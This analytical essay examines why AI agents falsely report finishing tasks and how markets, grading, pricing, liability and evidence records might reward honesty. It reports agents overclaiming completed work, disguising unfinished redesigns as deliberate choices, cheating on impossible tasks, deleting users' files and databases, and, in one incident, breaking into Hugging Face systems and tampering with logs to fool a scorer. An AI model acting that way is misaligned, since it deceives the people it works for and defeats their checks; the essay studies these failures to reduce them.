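Judgements like these affect training as well as the next sale. A company can train a model on ratings from people, as in RLHF, or on scores from automated graders, which may be sets of tests or other language models that read the result. Smyth and colleagues point out that training often gives one score to a whole run. If an agent does good work but adds a false sentence about how it checked the work, a high score reinforces that sentence along with everything else.

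A grader that reads only the final report is in much the same position as a buyer without a log, so the agent can raise its score by writing a more convincing report. Assertive wording may be enough, since Smyth and colleagues cite research in which it made answers seem more factual without making them so.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI similarly blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Its remedy was to reward models for admitting failure on impossible tasks.

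Honesty is easy to grade when a task is impossible, because any claim of success must be false and the grader can recognise a lie without looking at the log. When the task is possible but long, the grader has to find out how much of it the agent did. That difficulty could explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models still did badly on OverclaimBench after the remedy.

In April 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described a similar pattern, which he called "apparent-success-seeking", in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Greenblatt wrote that on tasks that are hard to check, models put effort into seeming to have done well. They skipped the trickier parts, claimed to have finished, and handed over long lists of what they had done, sometimes with check marks.

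In one case, Greenblatt asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to redesign a program so that users could interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model presented the leftover code as a deliberate choice for "backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the redesign, it said no.

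Agents usually answered such direct questions truthfully, which suggests that asking is an easy check for buyers. This check works less well once it becomes routine. Greenblatt set up a system that let the agent stop only after it stated that it had thoroughly completed the task and a checklist, and the agent sometimes made that statement when it was false.

Greenblatt also had other copies of the model review the work. They caught many problems but sometimes accepted false claims of success because the write-up was confident, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated got less done but looked better to the reviewers, so a company that used such reviewers as graders would reward some of the worst runs.

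This account draws mainly on one person's experience using Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, for unusually long and difficult tasks. Greenblatt says the problem should be much smaller in ordinary programming under close supervision, and that some of the failures may reflect limited ability. Greenblatt gave a 70 percent chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced on similarly difficult tasks within a year. But Greenblatt thought it very likely to persist on work that even experts struggle to judge, and doubted that commercial incentives alone would fix it there.

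Giving graders the full log should help, but agents may learn to fool them too. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to read the log of their actions, and they tested ways to tamper with it. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked actions.

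### Two explanations for false reports

OpenAI and Greenblatt both blame grading for agents' false claims that they finished a task. On this view, agents sometimes left a task unfinished during training, claimed to have finished it, and got a good score because the grader could not tell. Smyth and colleagues considered this explanation and another but tested neither.

The rival explanation is that training never separated finishing a task from claiming to have finished it. Suppose that every training task was short enough for the agent to finish, so graders never saw a false claim of completion, let alone rewarded one. The agent could still have learned either to finish the task and report it or just to report that it was finished, because both habits would have received the same score. Nobody would see which one it had learned until a customer gave it a much longer task, such as checking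 240 mathematical proofs. Researchers call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*.

Wen and colleagues' results show that the first process can happen, at least in small models. Greenblatt's observation that agents tended to skip parts where the omission would not be obvious also fits this process better, because an agent that had never benefited from hiding a gap would have no particular reason to choose those parts. It might still skip them because they are hard, though. METR's finding that models cheat most on its hardest tasks fits both explanations.

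The remedy for o3 can't settle the question either, because both explanations predict that it should help. Rewarding honest admissions on impossible tasks corrects the grader's mistake, and it also gives the model examples that separate doing a task from claiming to have done it.

An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by varying a model's training. Researchers would start with a model that reports honestly on long tasks. They would train one copy only on short tasks that it always finishes, and a second copy on long tasks that it often leaves unfinished, with a grader that sees only the report. Then they would test both copies on new long tasks. If the first copy now makes many false reports, the rival explanation is right about that copy, because no grader ever rewarded it for a false report. If only the second copy does, the grader caused the false reports. A third copy,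 trained on the same long tasks with a grader that compares the report with the log, would show whether better grading prevents the problem.

A company could also search its training records for runs in which an agent left work undone, claimed to have finished and received a high score. Finding many such runs would support the first explanation, while finding almost none would support the second. Both explanations could be true of the same model, for instance if its training included only a few long tasks.

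If graders reward false reports, companies that compete for better ratings may unintentionally make their agents less honest, much as El and Zou's models became more deceptive while learning to win customers. If instead the agents never met the relevant cases in training, competition for ratings did not cause the false reports, and a company could reduce them without giving up ratings it had won through them. Either way, the company would need to train agents on long tasks that they often fail to finish, and pay for graders that check each report against what the agent did. It has a commercial reason to pay for this only if customers can tell that the reports are more honest.

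## What the market for AI agents shows so far

Even customers who can tell that an agent misreports its work put pressure on the company that sells it only if they can leave. Some can leave easily, while others need months.

### Changing the model behind an application

An application that uses AI sends text to a model through a programming interface (an API) and gets text back, so a developer can often switch models by editing one line of code. OpenRouter, a marketplace, makes switching easier by offering hundreds of models through a single interface. Developers can also name a fallback model to use if the first one fails.

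In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud to study how buyers use this freedom. The top model on OpenRouter in 2025 typically led for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point. The ten most popular models in December did not exist ten months earlier and had only 20 percent of the market four months earlier.

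Some of this movement stayed within one company, as new versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mainly took users from older versions. A customer who upgrades this way may get a more honest agent, but the company that sold the less honest one keeps the business. The share of firms using several models rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in mid-2025, yet most of those firms still gave more than 90 percent of their work to one model.

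*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter traffic, found that most people who try a model soon stop using it. But about 40 percent of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using it in the fifth month. The study suggests that these models were the first to do a job their users needed, and that the users then built software and habits around them. OpenRouter probably attracts people who want to switch models, and its data leave out much of the AI use inside large companies.

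### Replacing an agent that a business depends on

Large companies find switching harder. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those surveyed, 47 percent said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past year while keeping the application around it. Of these, 70 percent needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36 percent needed more than a month. Only 13 percent found it almost effortless. Companies often had to rework the application or go back to the old model.

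Some of these companies may only have moved to their supplier's next version. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that 66 percent of enterprise teams upgraded to a newer model from an existing supplier within a year, while 11 percent changed supplier. It adds that companies often take on a second AI supplier but rarely replace one with another.

Payment records show the same habit. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software, tracks which American businesses pay for AI. Its sample covers more than 85,000 businesses and counts any payment during the month, so a firm with one subscription counts as much as a firm with thousands (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). *Anthropic's breakout month*, published by Ramp in January 2026, reported that about 4 percent of business customers cancelled each month at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that 79 percent of Anthropic's customers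 also paid OpenAI.

The overlap was still large in October. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8 percent of businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, and 56.8 percent paid for any AI. At least 28.6 percent therefore paid both, which is at least 64 percent of Anthropic's customers. A business with two suppliers can move work from one to the other without cancelling anything, so cancellations understate how much business a supplier loses when a customer becomes dissatisfied.

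A cancellation rate of 4 percent a month does little to weaken the incentive to be honest. For a customer who assigns one task every working day, it comes to about 0.2 percent per task. In the earlier example based on Shapiro's formula, a thorough job costs the company 6, the interest rate is 5 percent a year, and buyers notice only 5 percent of shallow jobs. Cancellations at this rate raise the price needed to keep the company thorough from just over 6.0 to about 6.2. But the formula assumes that buyers who notice a shallow job do leave.

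Some agents come with a product the customer already uses. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues call these "bowling-shoe" agents in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), because the platform supplies them as a bowling alley supplies shoes. They work well with the platform's data and tools, but the customer can't use them on other platforms. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) gives Google's Gemini as an example, since many businesses get it as part of Google's office software.

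Customers also find it harder to leave a supplier when they have built more on its tools. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) describes an August survey in which 52 of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's tools for building agents relied mainly on them, compared with 17 of 45 for Anthropic. OpenAI may therefore have fewer paying businesses than Anthropic but more that would find it hard to leave.

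### Capability, price and reliability

Buyers mostly pay for capability. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, sums up its findings as "money follows capability". It estimates that open-weight models handle 19 percent of the text that American companies process with AI but account for only 4 percent of the spending. A Chinese news report on the study, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word) for open-weight models and $0.70 for closed ones.

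Most buyers have not moved to the cheapest model as prices have fallen. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a later version of their study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes a passage that describes firms using lower prices to buy better models. On a scale of model intelligence, the median for the text they processed rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

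Price matters more when the products are the same. When several firms host the same model, Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cuts its price by 10 percent gains slightly more than 10 percent in use. Across different models, *State of AI* found that models priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. The second figure may understate how much buyers care about price, because better models tend to cost more. Still, if customers noticed the difference, a company that spends more to make its agents report honestly could charge for it without losing many of them.

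Cost has become more important during 2026. The share of companies that named token prices as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure rose from 11 percent in August to 23 percent in September, according to VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026). Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, from July, found that many businesses were sensitive to cost, but that OpenAI and Anthropic were not visibly losing customers to cheaper Chinese models. Kharazian expects customer service departments to choose fast and cheap models. Their share of AI spending rose from 0.8 to 13.3 percent between June and October.

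*State of AI* also suggests that developers hesitate to build on cheap models that are not quite reliable, though its data show what people used and paid, not why. A model can be reliable, in that it usually gives good results, and still misreport the tasks it fails. Ramp listed the companies' policy stances, product updates and billing changes as what had turned customers against OpenAI or Anthropic.

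The customers who spend the most are unusually able to check the work. Kharazian reports that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses in the sample, and that most of these are technology, finance and technical service firms backed by venture capital. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Menlo Ventures also finds that spending is concentrated in programming and chatbots, and says one reason is that agents can verify their results there.

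The market gives AI companies the most reason to prevent false reports about code, and much less reason to prevent an agent from falsely claiming that it searched widely when writing a research memo. Customers who use agents for work other than programming would still benefit if the honesty a model learns from programming carried over to their work.

In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) found that Sunday's share of the tokens businesses used in a week fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's share of card payments. Stevens infers that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours. An employee who is present when an agent finishes may notice a deleted database at once but never notice that the agent left a file unread. Few companies measure results closely, either. In VentureBeat's September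 survey, only 10 percent had a figure for the return on their AI infrastructure that their finance team had reviewed.

### Complaints without visible departures

The Economist's *AI agents lie, cheat and steal*, from August 2026, argues that misconduct by agents is discouraging businesses from using them. Jared Sine of GoDaddy told the magazine that a customer "snake-bitten once" would never go back. Cyera, a security company, said that a lack of trust had "stalled" adoption. Both firms sell products meant to make agents safer, so they have an interest in making these claims. In Ramp's data, the share of businesses paying for AI rose from 50.6 percent in April to 56.8 percent in October. The magazine's claim could still be true, since adoption might have grown faster if businesses trusted agents more.

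A business that stops using AI agents altogether also does little to help the honest ones, much like the buyers in the laboratory who could not tell sellers apart.

Public accounts of false reports describe customers complaining, but few, if any, clearly show a customer leaving for that reason. Nolan reports several complaints from 2026. The investor Matt Shumer said an agent running GPT-5.6-sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and the developer Bruno Lemos said the same model had wiped his company's live database. OpenAI acknowledged the problems and said it was working on them. Both failures were obvious, and Nolan does not say whether either man changed supplier.

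The best-documented complaint came in April from Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, who published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions. She concluded that the agent had become "lazy", cutting its reasoning short and choosing the easiest action over the best one. Anthropic said several programming issues were responsible, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

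In the same month, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the number of businesses paying it. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* puts their shares at 34.4 and 32.3 percent, and notes that Claude's users were complaining about outages, usage limits and worse results. Anthropic might have grown faster without these problems, and customers may need longer than a month to leave. But the episode is evidence against the idea that many customers leave as soon as an agent does poor work. It also shows that a company may respond to a well-documented complaint before it loses business.

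### Two views of commercial pressure

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has already improved how models behave. ("Alignment" means getting an AI to do what its developers and users intend.) The argument, published in April by the American Enterprise Institute, runs as follows:

1. Companies compete to release more capable models, and this pressure gives them a strong reason to build better tools for finding and correcting misbehaviour.
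2. Such tools now exist. Petri, an automated auditor, puts a model through realistic conversations designed to draw out deception, flattery or sabotage, and a second model scores the result.
3. A score gives engineers something to improve. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, called it the first alignment metric the company could "hill-climb on".
4. During 2025 the scores improved substantially at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as their models became more capable.

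Rinehart also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies become safer by trying things and fixing the faults they find, because each correction makes the next one easier.

The argument depends most on its first premise, which has the least support. Researchers who worry about dangerous AI would have reason to build tools like Petri even in a company with no rivals. Rinehart also calls xAI, the maker of Grok, "a different story altogether", although it competed in the same market. Rinehart accepts that the improvement may not continue as models become much more capable.

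Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay, also from April, starts from the view described earlier, that training rewards agents for work that looks successful. It then argues that commercial pressure will fix only part of the problem:

1. Misleading reports make agents less useful to customers, and to AI companies that want agents to do their own research, so the companies have good reason to reduce them.
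2. The companies will make most progress on failures that they can notice and measure.
3. An agent that learns to report honestly on work that is easy to check may still mislead people about work that is hard to check.
4. Misleading reports will therefore probably persist where even experts struggle to judge the work.

Much depends on the third step, and Greenblatt describes several ways it could turn out. If companies collect better training data only for tasks that are easy to verify, agents may stay just as misleading on the rest. If companies instead find training methods whose effects spread to every kind of task, the problem could mostly disappear, as long as the models are not secretly working against their developers. Greenblatt thinks that commercial incentives might "help a bunch" without solving the problem.

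Both authors expect scores on existing tests to improve, so Rinehart's evidence doesn't show which of them is right. Petri's scores come from conversations that somebody thought to stage, and a low deception score in those conversations does not show that an agent will admit it left a long file review unfinished.

Greenblatt's 70 percent chance of a great reduction within a year includes the case where the behaviour merely stops being one of the main obstacles to using agents. Greenblatt put the chance that it would virtually disappear at about 45 percent, and was more confident that agents would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work. The forecasts run until April 2027 and concern tasks that stretch future models as much as Greenblatt's tasks stretched Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so better results on a fixed set of tasks would not be enough to confirm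 them.

The evidence since April is mixed. In the file-review test by Smyth and colleagues, even Opus 5, the best model on this test, misled the user in most of the reviews it left unfinished. On Gray Swan's December tracker, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat in only a few percent of runs, which looks more like the improvement both authors expected. But the tracker tests cheating on ordinary tasks and has no April results for comparison.

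Customers seldom notice when an agent skips files, but a company with the agent's log can count the skipped files with a simple program. If measurement drives improvement, as Rinehart's argument implies, the successors of these models should do clearly better now that a test exists. If they improve on file reviews but still overstate how thoroughly they researched a memo, that would support Greenblatt's view.

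### Honesty in what companies publish

Companies advertise their models' good behaviour. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quoted by Greenblatt, Anthropic describes the model as "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin". This compares the model only with Anthropic's own earlier ones, so a customer can't use it to judge whether Anthropic's agents report task completion more honestly than OpenAI's.

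Greenblatt was sceptical of the claim. Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had also suggested very good behaviour, but Greenblatt found that both models behaved considerably worse in use. Part of the gap came from Greenblatt's unusually hard tasks, and Greenblatt thought part came from Anthropic tuning its models to its own tests. Commercial incentives to play down problems may also have contributed.

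The same card also reports that Mythos Preview, much like earlier models, cheated about 20 percent of the time when researchers gave it impossible tasks and clearly told it not to cheat. Nolan reports that OpenAI likewise admitted in 2025 that Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible programming tasks. Companies that treated these documents purely as advertising would probably have left out such unflattering results.

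A company that makes disclosures like these can lose sales if its rivals stay silent, because buyers may take silence as a sign that there is no problem. In Erlei's experiment, buyers moved to the cooperative AIs when they learned which AIs were cooperative, but the experimenter vouched for that information. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for trustworthy information about how well agents perform, which benchmarks and word of mouth would both help provide. They note that people will rightly worry about companies gaming the benchmarks.

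Some start-ups sell reliability directly. Scaled Cognition, co-founded by the Berkeley professor Dan Klein, promises to reduce what Klein calls "invisible errors", which are plausible enough to miss and add up over a long task. The company raised $100 million, according to The Economist. Its investors are evidently betting that customers will pay for fewer such errors.

### Whether honest models have gained customers

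The table shows Menlo Ventures' estimates of the largest companies' shares of business spending on models through APIs, and the percentage of businesses in Ramp's sample that paid each company.

| Company | API spending, 2025 (%) | API spending, 2026 (%) | Businesses paying, January 2026 (%) | April 2026 (%) | October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 55 | 19.5 | 34.4 | 44.8 |
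| OpenAI | 27 | 31 | 35.9 | 32.3 | 40.6 |
| Google | 21 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | – |
| SpaceXAI | – | – | – | – | 6.3 |

At first sight, the market seems to reward honest reporting. Anthropic's share of API spending grew the most, and its Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports in the file reviews. Google lost more than half of its share, and its Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misleading reports most often, though on only two of the five tasks.

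The other two companies fit this pattern less well. OpenAI also gained, although all three of its GPT-5.6 models misled the user in more than 90 percent of their unfinished reviews. SpaceXAI, which sells the Grok models, grew by 2.2 percentage points in October alone, even though Grok 4.7 cheats in about half of Gray Swan's runs. Kharazian credits SpaceXAI's growth to a strong programming product and a popular consumer agent.

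Four companies are too few to establish a pattern, and even a clear pattern would not show that customers were rewarding honesty. Anthropic's models may have won customers because they were better at programming. *State of AI* found that Claude models accounted for more than 60 percent of programming spending on OpenRouter for most of the period it studied in 2025, before any of the models in these honesty tests existed. Some people told Greenblatt in April that Codex oversold its work less than Claude did but was less competent at loosely specified tasks. If they were right, the customers who chose Anthropic that spring may have cared more about competence than about honest reporting.

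Buyers also could not have used Gray Swan's scores, because its tracker launched in December, after all the purchases in the table. Customers might still have learned from experience which agents to trust, in which case competition would have rewarded honesty without any scores. But the sales figures would look the same if customers had bought the most capable agent. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a company with growing revenue can spend more on training its agents to report honestly.

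A company's total sales also combine models that can differ greatly in how often they mislead users. On the file reviews, Claude Sonnet 5 was much more likely than Opus 5 to give a misleading report, but Anthropic's total sales include payments for both.

Better evidence would come from an update that made an agent more candid without changing its abilities or price. If customers reward honesty they can see, sales should rise first among those who check the agent's work or read independent tests. If sales fell because the agent admitted more of its failures, that would support the hypothesis that competition puts honest agents at a disadvantage.

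## Payment, liability and checking arrangements that could make honesty pay

Besides threatening to leave, buyers can use contracts to reduce what an AI company gains from a false completion report or increase what it pays when someone discovers one. Better checking can make discovery more likely. Sellers of customer-service agents have gone furthest in changing how buyers pay.

### Payment for each resolved case

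Businesses use AI customer-service agents to answer questions about orders, refunds and passwords. Many sellers now charge for each *resolution*, a case that the agent settles without help from a human employee. *Outcome-Based Pricing Models* (Mitchell, 2026) cites an HFS Research survey in which 76 percent of large buyers were open to paying for outcomes like this. Only 5 percent had signed such a contract by July 2026.

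A company that charges a business for every conversation earns the same whether or not its agent helps. If it earns money only from resolved cases, it has a reason to make the agent finish the job. But somebody has to decide which cases count as resolved. The customer usually knows whether the problem is solved but may never tell the business that is paying for the agent.

Fin, one of the best-known agents, costs $0.99 per resolution. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a case counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. The business therefore pays when a frustrated customer gives up, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the case to a person. When Fin runs on another company's helpdesk software, it treats 24 hours of silence after its last answer as a resolution. It cancels the charge if the customer later returns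 to the same conversation, but not if the customer takes their business elsewhere.

Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for its Help Agent, and promised at launch not to charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". Its product chief, Prasad Raje, described narrower terms to Martin in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. A case counts as resolved after two hours of messaging or ten minutes on the phone if the user has exchanged at least two turns of messages with the agent, given no feedback and not asked for a person. A business therefore pays $2 when an unhappy customer closes the browser tab without complaining.

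Zendesk relies less on customers' silence as evidence of a resolution. Under its older rules, it counted a resolution after 72 hours without activity if an AI confirmed that the agent's response was relevant. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) separates "contained" resolutions, where the customer did not follow up, from "verified" ones, where further signals suggest that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Businesses pay only for verified resolutions, but Zendesk verifies them itself. It also began to include contained resolutions in the success rate on its dashboard, so that rate could rise even if the agent did not improve.

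Other sellers have different ways of deciding whether an agent has completed its task. According to Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions*, a language model in Atlassian's own system decides whether a conversation is resolved. Atlassian does not yet charge for its agent but plans to charge per resolution. In *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, Sierra promises to agree the criteria for each outcome with the buyer in advance.

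| Agent | Price per resolution | What counts when the customer says nothing | Who applies the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | The customer leaves after an answer | The seller, by a fixed rule |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2.00 | The session times out after at least two turns | The seller, by a fixed rule |
| Zendesk | $1.50 | Other signals suggest the problem is solved | The seller's own evaluation |
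| Atlassian | Free so far | The answer seems complete | The seller's language model |
| Sierra | Negotiated | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

### How the seller's test can reward a false report

Suppose an agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way but has not issued it. The customer replies "Ok thanks", which Fin's terms give as an example of a confirmed resolution. A language model that reads only the conversation would also classify the customer as satisfied. The customer may wait a week for the money before complaining, and by then a 72-hour test has ended.

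Payment rules can also favour guessing over asking a question. Fin charges if the customer leaves after an answer, but not if the customer fails to reply to a clarifying question. In sales work, it charges $9.99 when it decides that a prospect meets criteria set by the business and $0.99 when it decides that the prospect does not, so the seller of Fin earns about ten times as much when the prospect qualifies.

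In the honesty condition, *f* is the extra fee from a false report, *W* is the value of keeping the buyer, and *a* and *b* are the shares of buyers who leave after an honest failure and after discovering a false report. With *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.8 and *W* = 4, the detection probability needed for honesty is 0.25 if the company gets the same fee whether it reports success or failure, and 0.5625 if it gets a fee of 1 only for a reported success. Payment per completed task therefore makes it more profitable both to finish the work and to falsely report finishing it.

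Sales commissions create a similar problem in other industries. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an undercover study of life insurance agents in India, who often recommended products that paid them a higher commission instead of ones that suited the customer. As few as 5 percent of the recommendations were suitable.

None of this proves that sellers of AI agents exploit their rules. Fin lets a business look up every conversation it paid for, and Salesforce offers full transcripts when a buyer disputes a charge. A transcript lets the buyer check whether the seller applied its rule correctly, but not whether the refund arrived. The commentary *Agentforce Help Agent* advises buyers to get the definition of a resolution in writing, because people tend to game any measure that determines payment.

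Sellers do compete over these definitions. Candace Marshall (2025), in *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters*, criticised platforms that charge for chats that time out. Marshall is a marketing executive at Zendesk, so this is partly an advertisement, but it gives buyers a good reason to ask how many of the cases they pay for are really resolved. If 34 percent of the cases that a business pays $0.99 for are failures, it pays $1.50 for each real success, which is the same as Zendesk's price. Competition on this point may soon decrease, since Salesforce has agreed to buy Fin.

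A contract could instead use evidence that the seller does not control, such as whether the bank sent the refund or whether the customer got in touch again within 30 days. Mitchell notes that many contact centres already use the 30-day test for their own cases. But the seller would have to trust the buyer's records, and a buyer could understate successes to save money. A flat price per case would still favour shallow work, since the seller earns as much from a password reset as from a complicated dispute.

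### A penalty for false reports

Suppose the company also has to pay a penalty *L* whenever a buyer discovers a false report. The two reports are then worth:

- False report: *f* + (1 − *qb*) × *W* − *qL*
- Honest report: (1 − *a*) × *W*

Honesty pays when

*q* ≥ (*f* + *aW*) / (*bW* + *L*).

With *f* = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, a penalty of 5 lowers the threshold from 0.5625 to 1.8/8.2, or about 0.22. Checking a sample of ten files, which has a 42 percent chance of catching four skipped files, is then enough to make honesty more profitable than dishonesty.

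When buyers rarely discover false reports, the penalty has to be much larger:

| Chance that the buyer discovers a false report | Smallest penalty that makes honesty pay (multiples of the fee) |
|---|---|
| 42% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 14.8 |
| 5% | 32.8 |
| 1% | 176.8 |

Cancelling the charge when a customer returns, as Fin does, amounts to a penalty of 1 and lowers the threshold only to 0.43. The company loses a fee it should not have received but keeps the fees from false reports that nobody discovers.

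The contract also has to distinguish between failing at a task and lying about it. Suppose the company owes 5 for every failure the buyer learns of, including those its agent admits. An honest report of failure then costs 5 for certain, while a false report costs 5 only if the buyer discovers it. This raises the threshold above its no-liability level, to (1 + 0.8 + 5)/8.2, or 0.83. The company has more reason to finish its work, but also more reason to hide any failure. If it instead owes 1 for a failure it admits and 5 for one it conceals, the threshold is 0.34.

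The laboratory result that liability works better than other safeguards is harder to apply to AI agents. The sellers in those experiments could not leave a problem unsolved, so they never had to choose between admitting a failure and hiding it. An AI agent may face that choice, because no contract can guarantee that it will finish every task.

Business software contracts commonly cap what the supplier must pay, and the effect on honesty depends on the size of the cap. A cap equal to the fee for one task encourages honesty no more than a refund does. A customer who assigns a task every working day pays about 250 fees a year, so a cap of one year's fees would be high enough to allow the penalty needed even when the chance of detection is only 1 percent.

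The buyer still has to prove a loss. If an agent skipped half of a security review, there may be no loss until somebody breaks in, and the buyer would then have to show that the intruder used a flaw in a file the agent had skipped. A contract could avoid this by setting a sum that the company owes once the buyer proves the report was false. The proof might be a log showing that the agent never opened the file.

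Insurance can weaken these incentives. If an insurer pays the penalty, the AI company has less reason to prevent false reports unless its premium depends on its record. Insuring the buyer can also cause problems, because a customer who expects the insurer to pay has little reason to check the bill. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a study in which some computer repair shops in Austria learned that an insurer would cover the bill. Kerschbamer and colleagues, who ran the study, found that insured customers' bills were considerably higher. The shops cheated mostly by charging for hours they had not worked. An insured buyer of agent work might similarly check completion reports less carefully.

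### What consumer law already requires

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces both competition and consumer law. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can face a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers.

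The guidance covers omissions as well as false statements. In one of its examples, a business whose agent looks for the cheapest deals should disclose how much of the market the agent looked at, what data it searched, and any limits to the results. An agent that searched three suppliers and merely implied that it had searched every supplier would probably fail this test. Smyth and colleagues used much the same standard when they counted undisclosed gaps as misleading.

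Consumer law protects people who buy for themselves, so it would not directly help a software company whose programming agent misreported a code review. It could affect dealings between businesses indirectly, because a shop that faces a fine for its agent's false statements has a reason to demand compensation or better evidence from its supplier. The 10 percent figure is a maximum, and a regulator can impose a fine only for a breach it discovers.

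The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) describes a possible future agent that manages a person's shopping, subscriptions and household bills. It lists safeguards that would make the agent trustworthy, including strong audit logs and clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions. The paper presents these as illustrations, not as new legal duties, and predicts that existing consumer law will provide most of the protection.

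Two of the risks in the paper directly affect competition. People who delegate more may become worse at noticing errors, making false reports less likely to be detected over time. They may also find it hard to move their data, preferences and the agent's memory to a rival, which would make it harder to leave after discovering a false report. The CMA suggests that common standards for permissions, logs and moving data between services would help keep these markets open to competition.

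### Records that link each claim to evidence

Penalties and payment tests both need evidence, but few buyers will read an agent's whole log. A *claim-to-evidence record* would make checking cheaper by attaching to each claim in a completion report the part of the log that supports it. For example:

| Claim in the report | Evidence to attach | What the evidence cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| "I read all 80 files" | Which lines of each file reached the model | Whether the agent read them carefully |
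| "All the tests pass" | The test results and the exact version of the code | Whether the tests cover the problem |
| "The fix is live" | The version number running on the live system | Whether the fix works for every user |
| "I found no strong evidence against the plan" | The searches and the sources opened | Whether a better search would have found some |

A record like this would have exposed the false claim in the Fortune story. It could also correct honest mistakes. If an agent had to check the version number before reporting that a fix was live, it could discover that the old version was still running.

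Checking each claim would not catch an omission, such as GPT-5.6-terra's failure to mention the modules it had not opened. The record should therefore begin with the user's request and list every file or step the request calls for, with a blank where there is no evidence. A separate program should fill in the record, because an agent that writes its own evidence can falsify it too.

This takes little work for file reviews. For a research memo, a list of searches can show that an agent did not search at all, but only an expert could judge whether it searched in the right places.

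Buyers who can't see a log can hide markers in the work. They might put an unusual sentence in ten of the 80 files and ask the agent to quote every such sentence it finds. If the agent skips four files at random, there is a 42 percent chance that at least one of them contains a marker, the same as when a buyer samples ten files. Planted defects are less reliable as proof of skipping, because agents also miss some defects in files they have read. If an agent read everything, had the 83.2 percent success rate from OverclaimBench and made independent errors, it would miss at least one of three planted defects about 42 percent of the time.

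An agent can also learn to find the markers without reading the files, by searching for odd sentences, so buyers would have to keep changing the markers.

### Certificates for agents

Buyers could rely on someone who has tested the agent instead of checking each job. Gaurav Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, proposes a system for agents that hire other agents. An agent can already list its skills in a public directory, but the listing doesn't show how often it succeeds, so a buyer can't use it to tell a careful agent from a careless one.

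The title refers to the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars, some of which are "lemons" with hidden faults. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then stop selling, so the average quality falls, and the price falls with it. Mittal expects the same to happen with agents if careful ones earn no more than careless ones. Errors also accumulate when agents delegate to each other. If three agents in a chain each get their part right 85 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right only 61 percent of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85).

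The proposal would work as follows:

1. An agent publishes a measured success rate for each skill. The listing names the test, its date and size, the version of the model and an expiry date.
2. A buyer can first give the agent a task to which the buyer already knows the answer.
3. An independent tester can run a public test and sign a full record of it, so that anyone can run the test again.
4. The tester can put up a bond, which goes to a buyer who suffers harm if a second run shows that the tester inflated the result.
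5. Results from real tasks update the agent's reputation, and old evidence expires when the company changes the underlying model.

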